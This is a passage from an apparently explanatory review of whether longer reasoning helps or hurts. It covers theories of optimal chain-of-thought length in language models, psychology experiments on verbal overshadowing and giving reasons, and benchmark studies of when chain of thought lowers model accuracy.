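The probability p of failing a step has two parts. The first is a fixed 1% risk of a slip, however easy the step is. The second comes from the difficulty of the step and falls quickly as the steps get smaller. If the steps fail independently and any failure ruins the answer, the chance of success over N steps is (1 − p)^N.

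| Steps | Chance that each step fails | Chance of a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.2% | 48% |
| 4 | 4.2% | 84% |
| 8 | 1.8% | 86% |
| 16 | 1.2% | 82% |
| 64 | 1.0% | 52% |

The best number of steps is 7 or 8. Beyond that, the steps barely get any easier, but each one still adds its 1% risk. Without that fixed risk, the success rate would not fall as steps were added, and 64 steps would succeed 99% of the time.

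The downturn also depends on mistakes being permanent. If a solver took 8 steps and then used more steps to find and fix half of its mistakes, without making new ones, it would succeed 93% of the time instead of 86%. Longer reasoning may therefore help or hurt, depending on whether the extra steps check the work or divide it more finely.

### A theory of the best chain length

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When More is Less*, developed this idea into a theory of how long a language model's chain of thought should be. They measure the difficulty of a task by T, the number of operations it requires, such as additions. The model completes it in N steps of T/N operations each. At every step it has to write down the right sub-question and then answer it correctly. In the simplest version of the theory:

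- The chance of writing the wrong sub-question is T/C, where C stands for the hardest task that the model's training covers. This chance doesn't depend on N.
- The chance of answering the sub-question wrongly is T/(N × M), where M is the model's ability. This falls as the steps get smaller or the model gets better.

All N steps have to succeed, so the model's accuracy is

A(N) = α × [(1 − T/C) × (1 − T/(N × M))]^N

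where α is a constant that doesn't depend on N. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best number of steps:

N* = T × Z / (M × (Z + 1)), with Z = W₋₁(−(1 − T/C)/e)

Here W₋₁ is the lower branch of the Lambert W function, which finds the w for which w × e^w equals a given number.

Suppose T is 24, C is 480 and M is 12. The best chain then has about 7.6 steps of 3.1 operations each. (A real chain has a whole number of steps, but the exact figures make the pattern clearer.) If the model's ability doubles, the best number of steps halves to 3.8. If the task is twice as long, the best chain has 11.5 steps of 4.2 operations. The theory predicts that harder tasks need longer chains with bigger steps, and that better models need fewer steps.

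Assuming that errors rise in proportion to step size simplifies the algebra, but it can't account for a large effect. If α is 1 and the best chain, with five steps, is right 96% of the time, the formula implies that a single step would also be right about 96% of the time, so splitting the task would hardly matter. Errors in real models probably rise much faster. Wu and colleagues trained small models to add and compared steps of twelve additions with steps of one. The training loss on the answers, which measures how badly the model predicts the correct text, differed by a factor of about 10,000. The loss on the sub-questions differed by a factor of about 3, which fits the assumption that this kind of error is roughly constant.

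Wu and colleagues extend the theory to other error curves, provided that errors fall toward zero, with diminishing returns, as the steps get smaller. They prove that accuracy still goes to zero for very long chains, but for the best length they prove only a low minimum. When sub-question errors are rare, a chain meets this minimum if it is long enough for each sub-answer to be wrong less than about 86% of the time. The minimum rises with difficulty and falls with ability, but that doesn't prove that the best length does too.

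### How well do the predictions hold up?

In the clearest test, Wu and colleagues trained models with the architecture of GPT-2, an early language model, and five to nine layers on addition problems with 12 to 80 operations. A special token at the start of each solution set how many additions the model did per step, so the researchers could vary the length of the chain while keeping the problems the same. Accuracy rose and then fell as chains got longer. The best chain length increased with the number of additions and decreased with the number of layers, and harder problems favored bigger steps, as the theory predicts.

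After reinforcement learning, a model trained on chains of many lengths used five-step chains most often on problems with 24 additions. Those chains were also the most accurate, at 96%. The theory predicts this too, because rewarding right answers should lead the model to use the length that most often produces them.

Their tests of ordinary language models are less convincing. They gave difficult competition math problems to four or more sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of Chinese models, and collected 60 solutions to each problem. Solutions of 14 steps were the most accurate for the smallest model (1.5 billion parameters), and solutions of 4 steps were the most accurate for the largest (72 billion). The best length was greater on problems the model failed more often, but the correlations were moderate, between 0.30 and 0.48 in most of the models and question sets they report.

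In these tests the researchers varied solution length indirectly, by showing the model worked examples of different complexity. They then counted the lines in each solution and grouped the solutions by length. A model may write more lines because it is already going wrong. The comparison of model sizes also used only 30 problems per model, and choosing the best of several length groups after seeing the results favors groups that did well by chance. This exaggerates the difference between the best length and the longest, which was as large as 40 percentage points for the biggest model.

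Other papers have found similar patterns. *Critical Thinking* (2025) reports that accuracy peaks at some length of reasoning across a range of models and ten tasks that involve logic or tracking changes. *Why Does Reasoning Length Converge?* (2025) finds that the best length for one Qwen model rises steadily from grade-school math to the hardest competition problems. It also finds that within three model families, the larger and better models converge on shorter chains.

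Another theory also predicts a best length, so these patterns don't show that Wu and colleagues have the right explanation. In *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?*, Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026) treat each step as a choice among m options. They argue that the error in such a choice grows like m^(2/d), where d is roughly the number of dimensions needed to describe the input. Each step multiplies the number of answers the chain can reach, while the errors only add up.

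Suppose d is 4 and there are 4,096 possible answers. The error in picking one directly is proportional to √4,096, or 64. Four successive choices among 8 options can reach as many answers, and their combined error is at most 4 × √8, or about 11. Twelve choices between 2 options bring the total back up to about 17. There is a best length, even though the theory has no fixed risk of a slip, because choosing between two options is not much easier than choosing among eight.

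Nadgir and colleagues dispute the idea that hard problems are necessarily those that need long chains, since in their theory the benefit of reasoning depends on the number of possible answers and on d. The disagreement is limited, because if d stays the same, their formula implies that the best number of steps increases slowly with the number of possible answers, doubling when the number of answers is squared.

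### Why neither explanation proves the other

Both arguments lead to a curve that rises and then falls, but the errors have different causes. Regression lost to take-the-best because it had learned unreliable weights from a small sample, even though its arithmetic was correct. In the addition problems, the model has every number it needs but carries out a step wrongly.

The remedies differ as well. Regression improves with more past cases, or with a prior that limits how much it learns from a few. A person who knows how to add but loses her place in a long sum instead needs more reliable steps or a way to catch mistakes. Take-the-best takes fewer steps than regression, so a person working by hand might benefit from both the shorter procedure and ignoring information, but the contest on 20 data sets measured only the benefit from ignoring information.

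Theories of chain length sometimes use statistical terms, which makes the two arguments look more alike. *Why Does Reasoning Length Converge?* describes chains that are too short as underfitting and chains that are too long as overfitting. Nadgir and colleagues go further and derive the error at each step from the limited data used in training. If they are right, limited data is one reason individual steps fail, but it wouldn't follow that a model should ignore part of a question, or that a forecaster with few past cases should think for less time. The variance that take-the-best reduces is also different from the variance researchers have measured in long traces, which is the variation between a model's repeated attempts at the same question.

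## Do people judge worse when they think harder?

The people in the recognition studies differed in what they knew. In other experiments, with jams, faces, sports results and cars, psychologists gave everyone the same information and changed only how people thought about it. In several of these experiments, people judged worse after explaining a preference, describing a face or predicting details. Extra thinking time alone has rarely made judgments worse.

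### Giving reasons

In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) had 49 college students taste and rate five strawberry jams. Before rating them, some students wrote down why they liked or disliked each one, while the rest answered an unrelated questionnaire. Wilson and Schooler then compared the students' ratings with those of trained tasters. The average correlation was 0.55 for the students who answered the questionnaire and 0.11 for those who gave reasons.

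In a second study, 243 students chose among college courses. Some analyzed their reasons and others evaluated every attribute of every course. Both groups' choices agreed less with expert opinion than the choices of students who did neither. Wilson and Schooler proposed that analyzing reasons can draw attention to criteria that matter little, while rating many attributes can make the options look more alike.

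A student who disagrees with an expert about jam isn't necessarily mistaken, since she may have noticed that she dislikes seeds. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) accepted that people's attitudes might even be better informed after giving reasons. So instead of comparing students with experts, they let them choose a poster to take home and asked a few weeks later how satisfied they were with it. Students who had analyzed their reasons before choosing were less satisfied.

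Sports predictions have a clearer standard, because one team wins. The book chapter *Basketball Knowledge Considered Harmful* describes an experiment by Jamin Halberstadt and Gary Levine (1999), who asked self-described basketball experts to predict the eight games in one round of the American college tournament, in 1995 and again in 1996. One group listed three reasons for each prediction and got 65.2% right. The other group was told to trust gut feelings and avoid analysis, and got 70.4% right. The betting market got 78.1% right.

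The groups differed by less than half a game per person, out of eight. Everyone in a given year predicted the same eight games, so a single surprising result could have shifted the scores of the whole group that gave reasons. The second group was told to trust their gut, so the experiment can't show whether giving reasons made predictions worse or trusting one's gut made them better.

### Describing a face

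The best-tested case of harm from putting something into words concerns memory for faces. In 1990 Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler showed people a video of a bank robbery. Some viewers then spent five minutes describing the robber, while others listed American states and their capitals. Afterwards everyone tried to pick the robber out of eight photographs. In one version of the experiment, 64% of those who had listed states chose correctly, compared with 39% of those who had described him. The researchers called this verbal overshadowing. Both groups wrote for the same length of time, so the delay can't explain the difference.

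Alogna, Attaya and colleagues (2014) repeated the experiment for a *Registered Replication Report*, a project in which many laboratories commit to the same methods before collecting data. Their first protocol mistakenly reversed the order they had meant to copy: participants described the robber straight after the video, then did a crossword for 20 minutes before seeing the lineup. Across 31 laboratories, describing the robber reduced correct identifications by only 4.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.9 to 7.2).

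Twenty-two of the laboratories then ran the intended order, with the crossword first and the description immediately before the lineup. The drop was now 16.3 points (12.1 to 20.5), from about 54% to 38%, and every laboratory found one. The new order put the description closer to the lineup but further from the robbery, so we can't tell from this comparison which interval matters. The police need to know, because witnesses seldom see a lineup right after giving a description.

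The robber was in every lineup, so a witness who became more cautious and answered "not present" was always wrong. Describing a face might therefore make people less willing to choose, even if it doesn't damage their memory. *The Effects of Verbal Descriptions on Performance in Lineups and Showups* (Wilson, Seale-Carlisle and Mickes, 2018) tested this by leaving the robber out of about half the lineups. When witnesses described him just before the lineup, correct identifications fell from 62% to 38%. The estimated rate of picking an innocent suspect also fell, from 9% to 7%, which is a sign of caution. But after allowing for caution, these witnesses were still worse at telling the robber from other men. Witnesses who described him straight after the video were not significantly worse. Researchers still disagree about how much of the effect is due to caution.

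Wilson, Seale-Carlisle and Mickes also found that descriptions written after 20 minutes contained fewer words that set the robber apart from the other men in the photographs than immediate descriptions did, but about as many words that fitted all of them. They then gave one description each to 128 students who had not seen the video and asked them to find the robber among the eight photographs. Nine students with an immediate description (14%) succeeded, compared with two with a delayed one (3%). Guessing would succeed about 13% of the time. These numbers are small, but they suggest how the harm could occur. A witness who has just written a vague description may look for a man who matches it instead of the man she remembers.

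A more recent study, *No verbal overshadowing in aphantasia* (2024), found the effect again in 70 ordinary participants but not in 61 people who lack mental imagery. That would make sense if the words interfere with a mental picture, although 61 people are too few to rule out a small effect.

### Predicting the details

An experimenter can also ask people for a more detailed prediction instead of asking for reasons. Yoon, Suk and colleagues (2013) reported in *The Devil Is in the Specificity* that people who predict the score of a soccer match are less likely to get the winner right than people who predict only the winner. They found this in 19 billion bets from a commercial betting business and in three laboratory experiments with between 65 and 100 participants each. In the betting data, people presumably chose for themselves whether to bet on a score or a winner, so those who chose scores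 may have known less or bet on different matches.

The laboratory experiments assigned people to predict either winners or exact scores. Kelly's (2015) dissertation, *Making Detailed Predictions Makes (Some) Predictions Worse*, identified two other problems with these experiments. Yoon and colleagues paid one group for correct winners and the other for exact scores, and the second group may have tried less because exact scores are so hard to get right. Typing two numbers also leaves more room for accidental errors than choosing a team.

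Kelly therefore ran 19 experiments in which 10,895 participants made 415,960 predictions about 724 professional games, mostly baseball and ice hockey. In most experiments, every group picked the winner as a separate question and received the same payment for a correct answer. Because sports results are noisy, she measured how often people picked the betting favorite rather than the actual winner. The table compares people who predicted only the winner with people who also predicted something else about the same games. In the first row, a few participants gave only a score, and Kelly inferred their pick from it.

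| Extra prediction | Games | Chose the favorite: winner only | Chose the favorite: with extra prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final score | 724 | 65.5% | 63.0% |
| Another relevant detail, such as each team's hits | 238 | 64.9% | 63.1% |
| An irrelevant detail, such as the temperature outside an indoor arena | 165 | 71.2% | 71.0% |

The effect of predicting scores appeared in 17 of the 19 experiments, but it has little practical importance. Favorites won 57.7% of the games, so switching from a typical favorite to its opponent lowers the chance of being right by about 15 percentage points. If 2.5% of predictions switch, accuracy falls by about 0.4 percentage points. Detecting a difference that small from results alone would take around 260,000 independent predictions in each group, and each of the laboratory experiments by Yoon and colleagues had at most 1,600. If the true effect in soccer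 is similar, their significant results probably came from luck or from the differences in payment and data entry.

### Is the problem too much effort?

Kelly used irrelevant questions to test whether people simply got tired or confused. Guessing the temperature outside dozens of arenas is at least as tedious as guessing scores, but people who guessed temperatures chose favorites almost as often as people who predicted only winners, and significantly more often than people who predicted scores. Fatigue therefore can't explain the effect.

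Yoon and colleagues suggested that predicting a score makes people think too hard about who will win. Kelly tested this in three experiments by offering 5 cents for a correct winner in some games and 20 or 25 cents in others. People reported thinking harder about the games with larger rewards, but chose favorites about as often. Those who predicted only winners chose favorites 70.0% of the time when the stakes were high and 70.1% when they were low. For those who also predicted scores, the rates were 69.2% and 68.7%. The participants who said they had thought hardest chose favorites slightly more often.

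The larger payments raised people's average rating of their own effort only from 5.4 to 5.8, so this test can't rule out harm from a much bigger increase in effort. But people who predicted scores did not report thinking harder than people who predicted only winners, so too much effort is unlikely to explain the difference between the two groups.

Predicting scores changed how people used the information on the screen, which usually included each team's record and which team was playing at home. In evenly matched games, people who predicted only winners were 17 percentage points more likely to choose a team if it had the better record and 14 points more likely if it was at home. Predicting scores reduced the influence of the record by about 6 points and of home advantage by about 12. The first therefore fell by about a third and the second by more than four fifths, whereas carelessness alone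 should have reduced both by a similar proportion.

This pattern also explains why the harm varied between games. When the home team had the better record, both clues favored the same team, and people who predicted relevant details chose the favorite 4.8 percentage points less often than people who predicted only the winner. When the visiting team had the better record, the clues conflicted and the difference was only 0.9 percentage points.

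Kelly thinks that predicting hits or scores brings to mind details such as the quality of the pitchers, which people then use to choose a winner. These details are relevant, but a team's record already reflects most of what they reveal. She inferred from the weights what people were thinking about, rather than observing it.

### Can people choose better by not thinking?

In 2004 and 2006, Ap Dijksterhuis and colleagues claimed that people choose better between complicated options after being distracted than after thinking carefully. They attributed this to unconscious thought, which they believed could handle more information than conscious thought.

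In a typical experiment, participants read about four cars, each described by twelve features, such as good or poor mileage, shown one at a time. They then spend a few minutes either thinking about the cars or being distracted by a word puzzle before choosing one. The best option is the car with the most desirable features. In six experiments by supporters of the theory, 62% of the distracted participants chose the best option, compared with 31% of those who deliberated.

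Other researchers struggled to reproduce this result. Acker (2008), in *New findings on unconscious versus conscious thought in decision making*, tested 98 students, combined results from 17 experiments and found little evidence of an advantage. Supporters replied that the effect depends on conditions such as how the experimenter presents the features and which puzzle people solve. Nieuwenstein and van Rijn (2012), in *The unconscious thought advantage*, used the recommended conditions in four small experiments and still found no significant effect.

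*On making the right choice* (Nieuwenstein, Wierenga and colleagues, 2015) then tested 399 students under those conditions. Each student made one choice after deliberating and another after a word puzzle. They chose the best option 58.2% of the time after deliberating and 61.9% of the time after the puzzle, a difference that could easily be due to chance. For each student's first choice alone, the figures were 55.6% and 55.2%.

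Nieuwenstein and colleagues also combined 61 results from experiments of this kind. Twelve significantly favored distraction, four significantly favored deliberation and 45 were inconclusive. On average, distraction had a small advantage of 0.15 standard deviations. But the significant results in its favor came from small studies, as would be expected if small studies with the opposite result had gone unpublished. A standard correction, which estimates the missing studies from the asymmetry of the published ones, reduced the advantage to 0.02. The correction assumes that unpublished studies caused the asymmetry, but the large experiment points to the same conclusion without that assumption.

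These results don't show that thinking is useless either. Nieuwenstein and colleagues suspect that people make up their minds while reading about the options, so neither the puzzle nor the deliberation changes much. Students who could deliberate for as long as they liked took only 23 seconds on average and chose the best option 56.9% of the time, compared with 59.4% for those who had to deliberate for three minutes. Both groups had the same information, so this comparison directly tests the effect of extra thinking time, which made no significant difference.

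### First answers and second thoughts

Evidence from handball is more favorable to quick judgment. Johnson and Raab (2003), in *Take the First*, showed 85 players short video scenes from games, froze the picture and asked them to say immediately what they would do with the ball. The players then had time to think of other options before making a final choice, which differed from their first answer in about 40% of cases. Expert coaches rated the first answers higher, on average, than the final ones. The options players thought of later also tended to be worse.

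A skilled player has seen thousands of similar situations and quickly found out whether each decision worked. If this practice makes good options come to mind first, most later options will be worse, and looking for more gives the player more chances to switch away from a good one. "Take the first" is a sensible rule for such a player, but it doesn't offer a beginner the same advantage because a beginner's first idea isn't based on experience.

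Many students believe in a similar rule for multiple-choice exams, that they should stick with their first answer. Kruger, Wirtz and Miller (2005), in *Counterfactual Thinking and the First Instinct Fallacy*, tested this by examining the eraser marks on the exams of 1,561 psychology students. Of 3,291 changed answers, 51% went from wrong to right, 25% from right to wrong and 23% from one wrong answer to another. The net gain was more than 800 correct answers, or about half a question per student. Kruger and colleagues argue that students keep believing the rule because changing a right answer to a wrong one is more frustrating, and therefore more memorable, than failing to correct a wrong one.

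A second thought is more likely to help when something specific has prompted it. The students in the exam data chose which answers to change, probably when they noticed a misread question or remembered a relevant fact, so the data don't show that students should reconsider every answer. The handball players had to look for alternatives whether or not they had reason to doubt their first answer.

### Where thinking longer helps

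Deliberation clearly helps when a problem has a tempting wrong answer that a person can check. *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making* (Frederick, 2005) gives a well-known example. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people immediately think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. They can catch the mistake by adding up the prices, since a 10-cent ball would mean a $1.10 bat and a total of $1.20.

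Even here, people correct themselves less often than the example suggests. In *The Smart System 1*, Bago and De Neys (2019) had people answer this problem under time pressure while holding something else in memory, then let them take their time reconsidering. Some people corrected a wrong first answer, but many of those whose final answer was right had given it the first time.

Forecasting world events offers no such immediate check, but people who spend longer on it seem to do better. Mellers and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, studied a forecasting tournament in which 743 people made more than 150,000 forecasts about 199 events over two years. The more accurate forecasters spent more time on the questions and updated their forecasts more often. They could use that time to read the news, so the correlation doesn't separate the effect of deliberation from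 the effect of information. More motivated or able people may also have spent longer.

The tournament provides stronger evidence about particular ways of thinking because the organisers randomly assigned people to receive training or work in teams. Working in teams that shared information and discussed their reasons improved accuracy. So did training in probability, which encouraged forecasters to ask how often similar events had happened before. In Kelly's experiments, a sports team's record provides similar information, and it was one of the clues people neglected after predicting a score.

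### Why reasons can mislead

The best explanation for these results is that asking people for reasons or details makes them give more weight to whatever is easy to put into words or has just come to mind. Someone tasting jam may find it easier to write that it is lumpy than to say why it tastes good, and then rate it lower for being lumpy. The same explanation applies to the witness who relies on a vague description. Kelly's experiments provide the strongest evidence for this shift in weight, although her participants predicted details and did not have to write reasons.

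Kelly reviews other research that points the same way. Roger Buehler and Dale Griffin found in 2003 that people predicting when they would finish a task, such as Christmas shopping, mostly thought about how they expected it to go and rarely about how long similar tasks had taken. People asked to think about their plans made significantly less accurate predictions. In a 1981 experiment, Richard Nisbett and colleagues asked social work students how likely it was that a client was a child abuser. Adding irrelevant facts, such as that he managed a hardware store, made the students give less weight to the relevant ones. The experiment changed the information rather than the amount of deliberation, but it shows how a useless detail, once in mind, can weaken the influence of a useful one.

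If this explanation is right, giving reasons should help when the easiest things to say are also the ones that matter. This is true of the bat-and-ball problem, where the useful reason is arithmetic, and of a forecaster who has learned to start with past frequencies. Fox, Ericsson and Best (2011), in *Do Procedures for Verbal Reporting of Thinking Have to Be Reactive?*, combined 94 comparisons between people who put their thoughts into words during a task and people who worked in silence. Saying thoughts aloud had almost no effect on performance, while describing or explaining them improved it on average. The harm in the jam and face experiments is therefore an exception that depends on the task.

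Kelly points out that predicting details could improve a forecast if it drew attention away from something the forecaster usually overrates. For the more common case, where predicting details makes the forecast worse, she suggests predicting the general outcome first and the details afterwards. For example, a baseball fan would pick the winner from the teams' records and home advantage before thinking about how many hits each team will get.

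## Do language models fail on the tasks where thinking hurts people?

A chain of thought improves language models' accuracy on many tests, so the tasks where it does harm are hard to find by trial and error. To look for them, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, adapted six tasks on which psychology experiments had found that people do worse after thinking in words. They then compared language models' performance with and without a chain of thought. Nearly every model did worse with it on three of the tasks, and the results on the other three were mixed.

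### Letter strings, faces and vehicles

The biggest drop in accuracy came in artificial grammar learning, where a grammar is a set of rules for producing strings of letters. A simple grammar might start every string with T, add any number of Ps and end with X, so that TX and TPPX are valid but TXP is not. People who have seen enough valid strings can often recognise new valid strings without being able to state the rules, and in some experiments they did worse when told to look for the rules.

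Liu and colleagues generated 100 more complicated grammars. For each, they gave the model 15 valid strings and asked about 44 new ones, half of them valid and half with one letter changed. This made 4,400 questions. GPT-4o got 87.5% right when it answered directly and 64.4% when it reasoned first. Guessing would score 50%. Accuracy also fell by about 2 to 9 percentage points in six of the other seven models they tested both ways. The exception, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did poorly either way, scoring 65.9% when it answered directly and 67.7% with a chain of thought.

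In the face task, each model received a picture of a face and had to find the same person among five other pictures. All the candidates fitted the same description of race, gender, age, eyes and hair. All six vision models did worse with a chain of thought, although for one the drop was small enough to be due to chance. Two scored below the 20% that guessing would give.

In the third task, a model had up to 15 rounds to learn which of two classes each of ten vehicles belonged to, with feedback after every guess. One clue, such as whether the vehicle suited a hot or a cold climate, pointed to the right class for eight of the ten. Each vehicle also had a unique license plate, and the earlier answers stayed in the model's input, so a model could get everything right from the second round by looking up the plates. Answering directly, GPT-4o took an average of 2.9 rounds to classify all ten correctly.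 With a chain of thought it took 12.5, or 331% more, and it often failed to do so within 15 rounds. Its score stalled at about eight out of ten, which is what it would get by following that clue and ignoring the exceptions.

### Three tasks without consistent harm

One remaining task was to spot contradictions, such as "if it rains, the match is always cancelled" and "it rained, but the match was not cancelled". People who first have to explain how two such statements could both be true are less likely to notice that they can't be. But with a chain of thought, GPT-4o improved from 53% to 94% on the largest set of questions. Liu and colleagues point out that the psychologists had deliberately recruited people without training in logic, while language models have been trained on a great deal of it and can apply it as they write. However, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus, which had done comparatively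 well without a chain of thought, mostly lost several points with one.

Another task shows two glasses of different shapes, one containing water. The task is to judge how much water to put in the other so that both would spill at the same angle. People do better by imagining the movement than by reasoning in words. The models scored between 31% and 42% on four-option questions, whether or not they reasoned in words. Liu and colleagues suggest that models have no experience of movement for verbal reasoning to interfere with. The test had only 100 questions, so it could have missed a modest effect.

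The last task was to choose the best of four apartments from 80 statements about each. Psychologists had attributed people's poor choices after deliberation to limited memory, but a model can look back at every statement. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus generally improved with a chain of thought, and GPT-4o changed little except on the easiest questions. Llama 3.1 70B did far worse with one because it often failed to give any answer after reasoning.

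The table shows results for two models that did all six tasks. The contradiction results are from the largest question set, and the apartment results are from the middle level of difficulty.

| Task | GPT-4o, direct | GPT-4o, chain of thought | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, direct | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter strings | 87.5% | 64.4% | 65.9% | 67.7% |
| Faces | 64.0% | 51.2% | 97.8% | 94.8% |
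| Vehicles (rounds needed) | 2.9 | 12.5 | 2.3 | 6.4 |
| Contradictions | 53.2% | 93.9% | 65.2% | 67.5% |
| Tilted glasses | 38% | 40% | 42% | 38% |
| Apartments | 57% | 56% | 62% | 72% |

The apartment task may not show a real difference between people and models. It comes from Dijksterhuis's research on unconscious thought, and later, larger experiments found no significant harm from deliberation in people either.

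Liu and colleagues argue that choosing tasks this way finds more harm than chance would. They compared their 50 results, one for each combination of task, model and condition, with 100,000 random sets of 50 results from earlier research on chains of thought. No random set had as large an average drop in accuracy. But this test treats the 50 results as independent, even though they come from only six tasks and several models tended to fail on the same ones. It is probably safer to say the method worked on three of the six tasks.

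### Is it the same failure?

The study's most quoted figure is a drop of 36.3 points on a subset of 440 grammar questions, where GPT-4o scored 94.0% answering directly and the reasoning model o1-preview scored 57.7%. Liu and colleagues compared two different models because they could not switch off o1-preview's reasoning. A fairer comparison uses GPT-4o alone. In a separate test on 440 questions from ten of the grammars, it again scored 94.0% answering directly but only 62.5% with a chain of thought, so most of the gap appears without changing the model.

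Even where people and models both do worse, the causes may differ. Liu and colleagues print one of GPT-4o's failed attempts at the grammar task. The model wrote that all 15 sample strings had seven letters, although nine are shorter, and then rejected a valid string for having only six. Few people would make that mistake, but language models have trouble counting letters because a token can cover several of them. One example doesn't show how often this happened, but it looks more like an error in carrying out a procedure than like the difficulty people have in describing a pattern.

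The face results fit the human explanation even less well. Describing a face may interfere with a witness's memory of it, but the models had the original picture in their input throughout. Liu and colleagues also tested 100 problems in which the candidates did not all fit the same description, so hair color or age could often identify the right person. With a chain of thought, GPT-4o's accuracy on these problems fell from 61% to 32%, a bigger drop than on the original problems. The drop should have been smaller if the trouble was that faces are too hard to put into words.

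The vehicle task is the closest match, because people who have to explain their answers also tend to rely on the general rule and miss the exceptions. But the harm disappeared when Liu and colleagues told GPT-4o to focus on the license plate and check whether it had seen the same one before. It then classified every vehicle correctly by the second round in all 15 trials, with or without a chain of thought. A hint to look at which pairs of letters occur together helped much less with the grammars, raising GPT-4o's accuracy with a chain of thought only to 68.4%.

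*Step-by-step analogical reasoning in humans and neural networks* (Russin, Kim and colleagues, 2025) examines how reasoning helps both people and models. Small networks trained on artificial analogies struggled to answer directly when an analogy combined symbols that had rarely appeared together in training. They succeeded if they first wrote down how the symbols were related, because this turned an unfamiliar problem into familiar steps. People seemed to use step-by-step work for another purpose, switching more often between possible readings of a puzzle when misleading similarities between words made it confusing. Both explanations might apply to people and models alike, but when five Llama models were tested on ordinary word analogies, the effect of a chain of thought varied, and it made one model worse.

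Liu and colleagues use the psychology literature to find tasks worth testing, and they don't claim that models think as people do. All the models they tested date from 2024 or earlier, so we can't infer from their scores how today's models would do on the same questions.

### Which tasks benefit?

The six tasks were chosen because reasoning was likely to hurt performance on them, so they don't show how often it hurts in general. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) collected 1,218 comparisons between chains of thought and direct answers from 110 papers. A chain of thought raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on tasks that involve manipulating symbols, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On everything else, the average score was 56.8 with a chain of thought and 56.1 without. Even that small gain may overstate the benefit of reasoning, because the direct answers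 used less computation. With the same amount of computation, a model could have answered directly several times and combined the results.

Sprague and colleagues found the same pattern when they ran 14 models on 20 sets of questions. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, up to 95% of the improvement from a chain of thought came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's response. They also separated planning a solution, such as turning a word problem into equations, from carrying it out. A chain of thought helped mainly with the second step, but a model did better still when it wrote the equations and passed them to a solver program.

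This may explain some of Liu and colleagues' results. To spot a contradiction, GPT-4o could apply a known rule of logic one step at a time. In the grammar task it had to guess the rules first, and careful work with a wrong rule still gives a wrong answer. The vehicle task had an easy procedure, looking up the plate, but when the model used a chain of thought, it followed that procedure reliably only after the researchers spelled it out.

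### Following instructions

An instruction such as "write at least 400 words and use no commas" takes little reasoning to understand, but part of it is easy to forget. *When Thinking Fails* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on two sets of instructions. The simpler set, IFEval, has 541 prompts with conditions that a program can check. Asking for a chain of thought made 13 of 14 models meet fewer of these conditions, and it lowered every model's score on the more complicated set. The biggest drop on IFEval was from 75.2% to 59.0%, in a small Llama model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell only from 90.6% to 90.2%.

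Reasoning built in through training made little difference. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 90.2% on IFEval with its thinking mode on, 0.4 points less than with it off. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 83.3%, and DeepSeek-V3, a related model without reasoning training, scored 85.2%. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. The clear harm came from asking models, most of them weaker, to reason before answering.

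Li and colleagues read more than 1,500 examples to see what a chain of thought had changed. It helped models produce valid formatting or use the letter q exactly six times. It hurt when models planned the content at length and then exceeded a word limit, or added a helpful comment to an answer that was supposed to contain only a quotation.

They also measured attention, the weight that a model gives to each earlier token when it computes the next one. When models reasoned first, they gave less attention to the words stating the conditions as they wrote the answer. That could explain the lapses, but the measurement doesn't prove it, because attention weights add up to a fixed total. A long stretch of reasoning would likely take some of that total from the instructions even if it did no harm.

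How the model uses the extra deliberation seems to matter. When Li and colleagues asked models to review and correct their reasoning and draft answer, seven of the 13 models with published figures did better on IFEval than when they answered directly. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, scored 74.3% with review, 63.6% when answering directly and 57.7% with an ordinary chain of thought. Reviewing may help on IFEval because the model can check its draft against a short list of conditions. On the more complicated instructions, models mostly did worse with review than when they answered directly.

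A later evaluation suggests the problem had become less general. *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025), by a team at the Chinese research institute BAAI, compared newer reasoning models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with versions or relatives that did not reason. It found that reasoning made instruction following worse only in Claude Sonnet 4 and the DeepSeek models, although more of the reasoning models had trouble in conversations with several turns. The team collected new questions so that the models would not have seen the answers, but the question sets were small and the margins of error were often wide.

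### Long proofs

Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026) found in *Boule or Baguette?* that how much it helps to work out many-step logic problems in writing depends on the problems, although Sprague and colleagues' results might suggest that such problems benefit most. They created 23 million statements of propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if", each with a proof that it is true or false. They trained some models to write the proof before giving a verdict and others to give the verdict directly. The training statements had proofs no longer than the median for their kind of problem, and the test statements needed longer ones.

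The title refers to two shapes of problem set. A "boule" is broad and shallow, with varied statements and fairly short proofs. A "baguette" is narrow, and the most extreme one has very long proofs based on the pigeonhole principle, that if there are more pigeons than holes, at least two pigeons must share a hole. This is obvious to a person, but proving it in propositional logic can take an exponentially growing number of steps.

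Models that wrote proofs usually did better on the broad sets, especially if they were large. Direct models did better on the narrow sets, by as much as 50 percentage points on pigeonhole problems. The Kempner Institute's *Boule or Baguette?* (2026), a summary for general readers, suggests that proofs help a model deal with varied problems, but that long ones dilute the information it needs for the answer. Li and colleagues' attention measurements fit this explanation. Tong and colleagues found a similar reversal in a much simpler task, deciding whether a chain of links leads from one symbol to another, and could analyse its causes mathematically.

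Part of the harm on long problems came from models that never finished their proofs and so never gave a verdict. Failing to finish is a different problem from reasoning to a wrong answer, and a system that switched to a direct answer after a certain number of steps might avoid some of the loss. Models that wrote proofs generally made fewer ordinary mistakes, such as calling a false statement true.

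The models also learned to copy proofs produced by a fixed search procedure, including its dead ends. Commercial reasoning models, which learn partly through reinforcement, could find shorter proofs, so Tong and colleagues warn against treating their models as fully representative of such systems. The experiment does show that many steps alone don't make written reasoning useful.

### Pictures

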